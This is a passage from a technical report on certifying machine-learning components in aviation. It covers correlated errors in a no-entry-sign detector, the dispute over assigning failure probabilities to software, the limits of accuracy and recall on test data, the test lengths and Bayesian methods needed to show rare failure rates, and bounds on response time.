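Recall is 90 percent in every row, so a regulator cannot tell from recall alone which row describes the real component. If misses were fully correlated, the network would need a recall of 99.98 percent, because eleven of the twelve pictures would add no information.

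The middle row is probably the most realistic, since some signs will be faded, partly covered or of an unusual design. If other misses are independent, the component meets its target only when fewer than about 1 in 6,700 signs are impossible for the network to detect.

High recall is not strictly necessary either. A network that missed the sign in exactly six of every twelve pictures would have a recall of 50 percent and never lose a sign. No real network misses signs this regularly, but the example shows that the targets for lost signs and recall are equivalent only under a particular assumption about the misses.

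Pai answers that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. The maker must verify the component against all of them on realistic, correlated sequences of pictures. This works as long as the requirements include the limit on lost signs. But the paper also argues that random behaviour lies between the best and the worst case, so any systematic behaviour that meets the requirements will also meet the safety target. That is wrong if the maker checks only recall, as the bottom row of the table shows. A maker who tested the network on single pictures in shuffled order could prove a recall of 90 percent and learn almost nothing about how often the component loses a sign.

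Correlated errors also cause trouble when a maker adds a second network instead of more pictures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes the same problem in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which people independently wrote programs from the same requirements. Each program was extremely reliable, but several programs failed on the same test much more often than expected. This correlation reduced the benefit of voting, but a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton still found that a majority vote of three programs was 5 to 9 times better than a single one.

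Neural networks may be worse in this respect if their makers train them on the same pictures. Delseny and colleagues suggest varying the training data, the type of model, the software framework, the sensors or the hardware, but warn that it is hard to estimate how much protection this gives. A conventional program would be the most obviously different check on a neural network, but makers seldom have one that does the job as well.

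### Whether software can have a failure probability

These calculations all assume that it makes sense to give a neural network a failure probability. DO-178C rejects this for ordinary code, stating that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

The FAA seems to have taken the same view in practice, though the evidence is second-hand. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Daniels, 2024) quotes a message to a mailing list for safety specialists from Mike Ellims, who had discussed the question with FAA representatives. He recalled that software in a fault tree should get a failure rate of zero. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Spriggs, 2015) quotes an older message in which Ellims explained that the FAA did not believe anyone could reliably calculate such a rate. On this account, engineers use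 zero to leave software out of the arithmetic, not because they think it is perfect.

Daniels and Tudor defend the traditional position. Real programs often do not have the same chance of success on every run, although many statistical models treat each run like the toss of a coin. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could have run without failure for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then failed the next day. Both programs would have had excellent records just before a certain failure. Software can also fail when the conditions of use change slightly, as happened when the Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4.

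Daniels and Tudor also note that, after nearly 30 years under DO-178C and its predecessor, they knew of no airliner destroyed in passenger service because software had failed to implement its requirements correctly. Software contributed to accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but in those accidents it met its requirements, which were unsafe. This record is good evidence for rigorous development of ordinary code, but it is less useful for neural networks, because training images replace much of the written requirements. When a network misses a faded sign, it is hard to say whether the software failed to meet its requirements or the requirements were incomplete.

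Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the leap-year example shows a textbook sampling mistake. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, its testers need a proper sample of the dates on which people will use it. The argument for using probability is that, although software fails systematically, nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will arrive. Pai's definition of failure probability expresses this idea as a formula.

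Experience with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain also supports the reply. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated, with high confidence, that the reactor's software-based primary protection system met its requirement to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. That target was modest because the reactor had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system. Littlewood and Strigini agree with their opponents that statistical testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion before a system enters service. Butler and Finelli (1993) had already concluded in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* that this would take exorbitant amounts of testing.

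Littlewood and Strigini also point out that the appeal to 30 years of safe flying is a statistical argument that lacks the statistics to support it. Anyone using the record as evidence about the next aircraft would have to show that most systems achieved their targets and that following the standard was the reason. This seems right. An excellent record under DO-178C supports continuing to use the standard, but does not by itself give the probability that a new system is safe enough.

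### Applying the dispute to a frozen detector

*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) sets out when the coin-toss model is valid. Engineers must define a trial that has a known starting state and ends in success or failure. Every trial must have the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier trials. An emergency shutdown device for a reactor can satisfy these conditions if it resets its memory after each use. Ladkin agrees that the model does not fit the example of a program with a running counter, which violates the conditions, but attributes this to a badly chosen trial.

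By this standard, a frozen detector is in one way easier to handle than ordinary software. The braking network stores nothing between runs, so it has no counter that could overflow. Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin-toss model might suit a simple safety interlock with the same property. However, a single picture is a poor trial, because neighbouring pictures are so alike. A whole approach to a sign is better, because approaches on different days at different airports have much less in common.

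Approaches are still not fully independent. If an airline uses the same airport every day and the network cannot detect one of the signs there, the airline's crews will get no alert at that sign on any flight. But the average for all flights could stay within 2 in 10,000, so a safety target set as an average allows this, although the crews who fly from that airport have good reason to object.

Changes in the conditions of use also remain a problem because, as Pai acknowledges, the failure probability stays constant only while the mix of inputs does. New paint, new lamps or a new route network can alter that mix. Delseny and colleagues argue that error rates from a data set cannot serve directly as safety indicators, because operations will differ from the data. Using a well-known mathematical bound on the difference, they find that a typical large network would need around 10^15 training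 examples to bring the margin down to 1 in 100,000.

Delseny and colleagues also discuss whether the probability is a frequency, such as the share of signs that the component loses over many flights, or a degree of belief based on everything the engineers know. They prefer degree of belief for rare or unseen events, and regard probability as a tool for building a certification argument rather than a property of the world. A rate of 2 lost signs in 10,000 is high enough to measure as a frequency, at least in principle. For a rate of one in a billion, engineers have to combine measurements with assumptions under either interpretation.

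### What each position means for approval

If a regulator followed the DO-178C tradition strictly, the network would get a development assurance level but no failure probability. But the braking network may miss the sign in one picture out of ten, so setting its failure probability to zero in a fault tree would hide an obvious cause of a missing alert. A more consistent approach would be to assume the network may fail at any time and rely on something else, such as the pilots. This is safe if the backup is good enough, but the maker gets no credit for building a better network.

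If the regulator accepts a failure probability, better network performance can count towards the safety target. The component still needs a development assurance level, because the probability covers only the network's wrong answers, not faults such as a programming error that puts the pictures in the wrong order. Pai expects that makers will have to meet both a development assurance level and a numerical target for the learned component, and that they will have to relate the target to the network's performance metrics.

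Delseny and colleagues compare the model's error rate with the acceptable risk to decide where the effort should go. If the error rate is far below the acceptable risk, existing development standards are enough. If the two are similar, the maker has to control the model's errors and ordinary engineering mistakes together. If the error rate is far above the acceptable risk, stricter development will not help, and the system needs a safeguard independent of the model.

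The braking network misses up to 1 picture in 10 against a target of 2 lost signs in 10,000, so on its own it needs such a safeguard. The twelve-picture rule improves the figure but is not independent, because it uses only the same network's answers. The pilots are independent, but the hazard already counts as MINOR because of them, so the maker cannot count them again to excuse a component that loses more signs than its target allows.

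Neither position is a complete answer for the most severe hazards. Littlewood and Strigini would combine evidence of good development with results from testing and operation, and have worked on ways to quantify the combined evidence. EASA also seems unwilling to rely on development rigour alone. Daniels and Tudor report that, at a meeting one of them attended, the agency said it would not accept rigour as the only protection against a common error that disables all the flight controls. They add that the draft document behind this position was never formally issued.

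A derived target specifies the performance a component must reach, but not how much evidence is needed to show that it does. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list many kinds of relevant evidence in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report that Pai co-wrote, but leave open how much would be sufficient for a given level of criticality.

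## Accuracy and recall on test data, and what they cannot show

To find out whether a model meets its target, the developer runs it on labelled examples kept out of training and counts the errors. Counting errors is much easier than using the counts to establish how the model will perform in service. For the strictest safety targets, no test of practical length can show that the model will meet them in service.

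### The usual metrics

A yes-or-no detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Engineers set out the four counts in a table, the confusion matrix. The obstacle detector that was 97 percent accurate on 1,000 pictures has this one:

| | Detector reports an obstacle | Detector reports a clear runway |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle present | 20 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN), or misses |
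| Runway clear | 10 false positives (FP), or false alarms | 950 true negatives (TN) |

The common metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all pictures = 970/1,000 = 97 percent
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 20/40 = 50 percent
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 20/30 = 67 percent
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57 percent

Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and Delseny and colleagues say designers choose it when they do not want to favour either. The maker of a runway warning system usually has a reason to favour one, so F1 alone is a poor basis for approval.

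Some models output a number instead, such as the distance to the runway. Engineers compare each estimate with the true value and combine the errors. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, and it gives large errors more weight. R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so a perfect model scores 1.

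Suppose a model estimates 1,000 distances spread evenly between 0 and 3,000 metres. It is off by 1 metre on 999 of them and by 300 metres on the other. Its mean absolute error is 1.3 metres, its root mean square error is 9.5 metres and its R² is 0.9999. Only the maximum error, 300 metres, indicates how wrong the model can be, and further testing could reveal a larger one.

### Base rates

Obstacles on runways are rare, so accuracy is an almost useless measure of a detector. If 100 of a camera's 100,000 frames contain an obstacle, a detector that always reports "clear" is 99.9 percent accurate even though it misses every obstacle.

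Suppose a real detector finds 99 of the 100 obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the clear frames. With one miss and 999 false alarms, it is 99.0 percent accurate, so anyone choosing by accuracy would prefer the detector that does nothing, which is 99.9 percent accurate.

Only about one in eleven of the real detector's alarms is genuine. Its maker could hide this by testing it on equal numbers of clear and blocked runways, where its precision would be 99 percent. A precision figure therefore means little unless the maker also states how common obstacles were in the test and how common they are in service.

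Developers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of clear frames that trigger an alarm as the alarm threshold varies. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that the area can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. The 999 false alarms look harmless as 1 percent of the clear frames, but a curve of precision against recall would show the problem.

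### Weak spots and unequal errors

A model can have a good average score and still have a serious weakness. If a detector finds 99 percent of obstacles by day and 60 percent at night, and 95 percent of the test obstacles appear by day, its overall recall is 97 percent.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a more realistic case, a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft under development at the company Xwing. On validation images, the detector's average precision was 0.89 for the box it drew around the runway and 0.99 for the positions of the corners. Average precision combines precision across many levels of recall and counts a detection as correct if it lies close enough to the true runway.

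The safety assessment allowed one failure in 10,000 approaches. Durand and colleagues tested the detector on simulated approaches and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the target. They had deliberately stopped the search early to show what a maker could do after missing a target, so the estimate should not be used to judge the product. But the failures depended on distance from the runway, which could not be seen from either score. They suggest, for example, switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target.

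Accuracy also counts all errors equally. A detector that missed 30 of the 40 obstacles in the 1,000 pictures but raised no false alarms would be 97 percent accurate, and so would one that found all 40 but raised 30 false alarms. Delseny and colleagues point out that for a car, failing to detect a pedestrian is catastrophic, while braking for one who isn't there is a lesser hazard, yet the formulas that guide training usually penalize both errors equally. They discuss a proposal to weight each error by its expected harm. This is sensible, but someone has to choose the weights, and the harm done by a false alarm on a runway depends on the aircraft's speed at the time.

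A maker can address weak spots and unequal errors by reporting misses and false alarms separately for each condition. This requires a larger test. Showing the same low miss rate by day, at night, in rain and in snow takes about four times as many pictures as making one overall claim.

### Do the test pictures resemble service?

A test result applies to the conditions of the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

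A complete test set includes every condition in the operating domain, while a representative one has them in the right proportions. A maker can collect extra pictures of rare conditions and then correct the proportions by weighting, but weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the data. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of obstacles by day and 10 percent at night. A test set split equally between day and night gives a miss rate of 5.5 percent. For an airline that makes a tenth of its flights at night, the weighted rate is 1.9 percent.

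Xwing narrowed the problem by training the detector on every runway where it expected to use the system, including those at the 65 airports its cargo airline served. Durand and colleagues call this "healthy" overfitting. This is reasonable for a small operator with fixed routes, but a good test result would then be little evidence of how well the detector works at any other airport.

Research projects often skip this question. In *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) checked published work on YOLOv8, a widely used program that finds objects in pictures, against the steps in EASA's guidance. They chose YOLOv8 because an aircraft has to detect an object before it can avoid hitting it. They found information on precision, recall, speed, picture size and training settings, but nothing on the completeness and representativeness of the data, generalisation bounds,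 robustness in adverse conditions, rare cases or worst-case execution time.

Even the entries that could be filled came from unrelated projects, and no single project filled more than five. The entry for splitting the data came from a study of ripening melons that used 124 test pictures, and the test result came from a study of helmet violations. None of these projects was trying to certify anything, so the gaps reflect what researchers usually publish rather than what is possible. But a company that adopts a popular detector because of its published scores gets very little of the evidence that EASA asks for.

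Label errors also limit what a test can show. If people mislabel one picture in 1,000, a perfect detector will appear to make about ten errors in 10,000 pictures, and its maker cannot demonstrate an error rate of one in 10,000 without rechecking the labels. Correct labels are even harder to get in service. If a warning makes the crew stop, nobody sees what would have happened had they continued. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing the missing outcome by simulation, but the result then depends on the simulator.

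### Thousands of frames from a few flights

Misses of the same sign tend to occur together, as happened with the braking system. Because frames in a video are related in this way, a video test has fewer independent samples than pictures. Xwing's certification set, which the developers were not allowed to see, had 3,488 pictures from only nine flights. Durand and colleagues kept all the pictures from each landing together, in either the training data or the certification data. A random split would have put nearly identical frames in both, and the test would partly have measured memory.

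The 3,488 pictures are still not independent. A standard correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pictures per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same flight. With about 388 pictures per flight, even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the set to the equivalent of 88 independent pictures. If every picture from a flight gave the same result, the set would be equivalent to nine.

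### How many trials a small probability needs

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a given *p* with 95 percent confidence, the test must be long enough that a component with that failure rate would get through it at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, taking logarithms gives *np* ≥ 3.0. So *n* independent trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

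The component that looks for no-entry signs is allowed to lose at most 2 signs in 10,000. To show that it meets this target, its maker needs about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no losses. Showing that the network's recall is at least 90 percent takes only 29 independent pictures without a miss. The component's target is the one that matters to the crew, and testing it takes about 500 times as many trials.

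For targets per flight hour, the rule gives these figures. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year:

| Target, per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

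With one failure, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the sign detector would need nearly 24,000 encounters. With two failures, it would need more than 31,000. The detector must also be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If it loses 1 sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a loss. For a 90 percent chance, its loss rate would have to be nearly 30 times lower than the target.

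Hoeffding's inequality, which gave a simple generalisation bound for EASA's objective, is far looser than the 3/*n* rule. With 10,000 pictures, its two-sided form, which limits the error in both directions, gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, while the 3/*n* rule gives 0.03 points if there are no failures. Hoeffding's margin is wide because it has to hold for any error rate, including rates near 50 percent, where results vary most by chance.

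Both calculations assume the maker fixed the model before choosing the test pictures. A bound based on the training pictures is much weaker, because training picks weights to suit those pictures. Delseny and colleagues explain that such a bound must hold for all possible weights at once, and that traditional bounds of this kind are too loose to account for how well deep networks perform.

A rough calculation shows how loose the bound is. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. Extending Hoeffding's inequality to cover all of them replaces ln(1/*δ*) with about 22 million. With the 23,442 real pictures in Xwing's training set, the margin would be more than 2,000 percentage points, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Tighter bounds exist, but a separate test set avoids most of the difficulty.

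The test set has to stay separate from development, because developers who keep changing the model until it passes are in effect training it on the test. Durand and colleagues propose that a certification team hold the test pictures and tell developers only the general nature of any failures.

### The classic arguments about one in a billion

Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they doubted that anyone could afford to test more than about ten.

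Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second still needs more than a million years of testing, but one with a single input per day needs 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because flight controls run many times a second. It fits some learned components better. For example, an aircraft may pass only two no-entry signs per flight, and a computer can process stored pictures of signs very quickly. However, getting enough independent pictures and labelling them correctly is difficult.

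Fixing errors as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help much either. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so later repairs bring smaller gains. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network probably increases this risk, because it can change every weight to correct a few answers.

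Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a run without failures. If a system has run for time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving a further million. To have an even chance of surviving a further billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion without a failure.

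A maker's good record adds less assurance than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding on the next. After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Combining a good record with a long test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

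Littlewood and Strigini argued that a target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable even though no test can confirm it. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Other writers took the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also objected to people using their argument to defend certification without any numbers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore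 added that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Bayesian replies

The 3/*n* rule ignores everything the engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior distribution, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that classical confidence, which the 3/*n* rule uses, expresses how severely a test challenges an unreliable system, while a Bayesian result is a probability that the failure rate is low enough.

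Few engineers could justify a complete prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started a line of work, conservative Bayesian inference, that asks for much less. The assessor states one or two beliefs, such as 90 percent confidence that the developers met their engineering goal. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior distribution that agrees with those beliefs. If the assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and the requirement is a rate of at most *b*, then after *n* trials without a failure the confidence that the component meets the requirement is at least

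*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [ *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n* ]

For the sign detector, *b* is 2 in 10,000. Suppose its developers aimed for a rate ten times lower. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident that they achieved it needs about 4,200 encounters without a loss to reach 95 percent confidence in the requirement, compared with 15,000 under the classical rule. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 16,400, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the number of encounters needed.

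*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applied this method to self-driving cars, for which road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could make the testing feasible. That is plausible for modest targets, but for a target of one failure in a billion hours, the assessor who starts at 90 percent confidence would still need more than 800 million hours of testing.

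Much depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Salako and Muhammad suggest asking experts to consider independent tests, the rigour of development and experience with similar systems. They accept that this may not produce a single correct value, and recommend checking whether other values would change the conclusion. There may be little experience with similar systems when a network is the first of its kind in an aircraft.

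Their result makes the choice of metric more important. They imagined an assessor who was 95 percent confident in a vehicle's safety monitor after about 900 billion classifications without a failure. The monitor then failed once. To regain that confidence, the assessor would need about 10 billion more failure-free classifications if they recorded only that a failure had occurred, but could need about 10 trillion if they recorded whether it was a miss or a false alarm. Under weaker prior assumptions, no amount of testing would be enough.

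More detail leads to a harsher result because a single miss can be strong evidence against a monitor. The assessor may start out believing that a good monitor would almost never miss anything and that its rare errors would nearly all be false alarms. A bad monitor would then be much more likely than a good one to produce a miss. An assessor who counts only total errors, as in measuring accuracy, loses this information. These are worst-case figures for an illustrative target, and an assessor with a less pessimistic prior would regain confidence sooner.

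Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor has some doubt that trials are independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence. Such a run may mean that the system has been working in easy conditions all along, as when a detector is tested only on a million clear frames in good weather.

### Looking for rare failures in simulation

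Engineers can also make a test more efficient by choosing difficult conditions on purpose. In importance sampling, they create dangerous conditions more often than these occur in service, then give each failure a smaller weight:

estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) Σ *e*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *e*(*x*) is 1 if the component fails in condition *x*, *p*(*x*) is how often that condition occurs in service, and *q*(*x*) is how often it occurs in the test. If fog and low sun coincide on one approach in 10,000 and the simulator produces them in half its runs, each failure in those conditions counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

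Bayesian safety validation, which Durand and colleagues used on the runway detector, also chooses which points in the operating domain to test. It runs the detector at a few points and fits a second model that takes less compute to run and predicts where failures occur. It then picks new points that should improve the prediction, especially near the boundary between success and failure. The published example stopped after 33 rounds. If failures occurred at the target rate of one in 10,000, random testing would usually have found none in so few trials.

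The estimated failure probability still depends on the assumed frequencies. For simplicity, Durand and colleagues varied only the glide slope and the distance, and assumed that distances near the runway were the most common, which puts only about 1.2 percent of cases between 3.5 and 4 nautical miles away. A camera filming at a steady rate during an approach from 4 nautical miles at constant speed would take 12.5 percent of its pictures in that range. If the detector failed only there, the two estimates would differ by a factor of ten for the same detector. The target also applies to a whole approach, which contains many pictures, so the maker would need a rule for when wrong answers together count as a failed approach.

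Simulators also have errors. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests practical, but point out that doubts then shift to the test equipment and the program that checks each answer. In a camera system, the network may also respond differently to a simulated runway than to a real one. Durand and colleagues want flight tests at selected points to check the simulator. A few flights can expose a bad simulator, but they cannot show that it is accurate to one part in a billion.

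### Where accuracy is enough

The evidence required depends on the component's role, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes. If a wrong output has no effect on safety, there is no safety target to meet, and the maker and customer can agree on whatever accuracy is useful. Accuracy may also be nearly enough for advice that a pilot can easily check and ignore, such as a recommended cruising altitude, provided that bad advice is obvious. Even then, any score should be compared with that of a trivial model, such as the always-clear detector.

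Accuracy is also conclusive in the unusual case where engineers can test every possible input. A network with two 8-bit inputs has only 65,536 possible combinations. If it gets all of them right on the aircraft's own hardware, it will be right in service however often each one occurs, as long as the hardware works. Camera systems have far too many possible inputs to test this way.

Components with modest numerical targets, such as the sign detector, fall between these extremes. At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters would take 7,500 flights, which a fleet could record with the alert switched off. Recall per encounter, broken down by airport and weather, would be strong evidence about missed signs, though the maker would still have to count false alerts separately. The recordings must all test the same version of the network, so if the maker retrains it halfway through, the count starts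 again, although the maker can run the new version on the pictures already stored.

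## Learning time and response time

A detector that finds every sign in a test can still fail in service because it responds too late. Tests on stored pictures don't reveal this because they set no time limit for each picture. Response time therefore needs its own target, which engineers can derive from the hazard, as they do for recall. Learning time needs a safety target only if the component keeps learning in flight.

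### The braking system's time budget

The system that looks for no-entry signs has to warn the pilots while the aircraft can still stop. Pai lists the figures, which go back to Dmitriev and colleagues. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 metres per second squared, and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The rest is arithmetic:

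- Distance covered while the pilot reacts: 15.43 × 3 = 46.3 metres
- Distance covered while braking: 15.43² / (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres
- Distance left for detection: 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 = 18.9 metres

The aircraft covers those 19 metres in 1.2 seconds. In that time the system must take twelve pictures, search them, apply the six-out-of-twelve rule and sound the alert. If the pictures are a tenth of a second apart, the twelfth arrives 1.1 seconds after the first. That leaves about 0.12 seconds for it to pass through the network, the rule, the controller and the cockpit warning system. Halving the interval would leave 0.67 seconds, but neighbouring pictures would then be more alike, and the network would be more likely to miss the sign in all of them.

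The budget is also sensitive to its assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Time left for detection |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 seconds |
| Pilot takes 4 seconds to react | 0.2 seconds |
| Aircraft taxis at 35 knots | 0.2 seconds |
| Brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared | 0.6 seconds |
| System brakes at once, without waiting for the pilot | 4.2 seconds |

If the aircraft brakes at less than about 3.1 metres per second squared, no time is left. Automatic braking looks attractive, but a false detection would then stop the aircraft instead of just annoying the crew.

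The time budget also affects which pictures should count towards recall. Detecting a sign at 30 metres does not help a pilot who needs 66 metres to stop. Signs look larger up close and are presumably easier to find, so a network that misses most signs at 80 metres could still have a recall of 90 percent on a test set with pictures from every distance. The maker should measure recall on pictures taken between 85 and 66 metres from the sign.

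### Averages, percentiles and the worst case

Developers usually report average latency, the total processing time divided by the number of inputs. It is useful for choosing a processor, but the average can be well within the limit even when some answers come far too late.

A high percentile is more informative. If the 99th percentile is 100 milliseconds, 99 runs in 100 finish within that time. At ten pictures a second, a camera produces 36,000 pictures an hour, so up to 360 answers an hour could still be late. A system can discard late answers and count them as misses. A network with a recall of 90 percent whose answers are late 1 percent of the time then has an effective recall of 89.1 percent, which is below the braking system's requirement. Late answers may also come in clusters, such as when the processor is overloaded, and a cluster does far more harm under the twelve-picture rule than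 the same number of late answers spread over an hour.

Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a given processor, for any input and any starting state of the hardware. Engineers rarely know it exactly, so they try to prove an upper bound. The bound covers only the computation, while response time also includes the time taken by the camera, data transfer and any waiting in queues.

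A measured maximum is not such a bound. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) timed a neural network controller on several processors, with 1,000 test cases for each result. In one set of cases, an AGX Orin took 1.23 milliseconds on average and 2.99 at most, while an AGX Xavier, an older model, took 0.99 on average and 1.77 at most. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 independent runs support only the claim that at most about 3 runs in 1,000 take longer than the longest one observed. At ten runs a second, that allows about 108 slower runs an hour, and the test does not show how much slower they might be. The study also timed a safety filter that checks the network's actions, both alone and in series with the network. Such a check adds to the response time if it must finish before the output can be used.

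The label "worst case" can also be misleading. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) describes a network for aerospace power systems that runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the developer configures for one job. Its average latency was 6.90 milliseconds and its "worst-case" latency was 14.40. The second figure is also an average: the developers timed 1,000 samples of each class of fault or disturbance and reported the mean for the slowest class. If 999 samples in that class had taken 14 milliseconds and one had taken 414, the figure would have been the same. The developers also subtracted the time for sending data between the board and the host computer. That is fair for comparing chips, but an aircraft would have to spend some time moving data too.

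A single answer may need many runs of the network. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports an average of 0.6 milliseconds per run on a modern computer for a system that issues one advisory a second. The system needs hundreds of runs for each advisory because it has to allow for uncertainty about where other aircraft are, look ahead to see how long an advisory will last, and handle up to 30 intruders. Three hundred runs would take 0.18 seconds on that computer, and more than a second on avionics six times slower.

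### Why the worst case is hard to bound

Response time varies even though a frozen network usually does the same multiplications and additions for every picture. Some of the variation comes from the code around the network, such as a step that merges overlapping boxes and takes longer when there are more of them. Much of the rest comes from the hardware.

Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than main memory. Suppose a fetch takes 1 nanosecond from the cache and 100 from main memory, and 99 percent of fetches find their data in the cache. The average fetch then takes about 2 nanoseconds. An engineer who cannot prove which fetches will use the cache has to assume 100 nanoseconds for all of them, a bound 50 times the average. Measuring the program's running time avoids this overestimate but does not guarantee a bound. *Deep Neural Network Approach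 to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) points out that nobody can assume the tests included the worst input or started from a safe hardware state. It proposes using a neural network to predict the worst case before anyone runs the program, which may help in early design but proves nothing about the finished system.

Accelerators such as graphics processors add to the difficulty because they do many operations at once and their designers have aimed at good average speed. Cores that share main memory also have to wait for one another, so the detector's timing depends on what else is running. A maker who times the detector on an otherwise idle processor will miss those delays.

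*Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) describes a design that prevents cores from competing for shared memory. Each core has its own local memory, and a central core manages access to the shared memory on a timetable that the compiler works out in advance. Existing hardware with predictable timing is much slower than graphics processors. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) favours FPGAs as a compromise for aircraft, where hardware must have a predictable execution time to be certified.

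An upper bound on response time can be proven for small neural networks. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) used Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing, to run the networks that control a model racing car. The controller had to produce an output every 100 milliseconds, and the analysis guaranteed one within 82.83 milliseconds. The guarantee depended on fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the time for each operation was too hard to predict to guarantee the deadline. Proving a bound for a network that processes camera images on an airliner would be much harder.

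For the braking alert, a well-measured high percentile of response time might be enough, because the hazard is MINOR and the twelve-picture rule allows for a few late answers. A network in the flight controls would need a proven upper limit on response time, or a simpler controller that takes over when an answer is late.

### Two methods with similar scores and very different speeds

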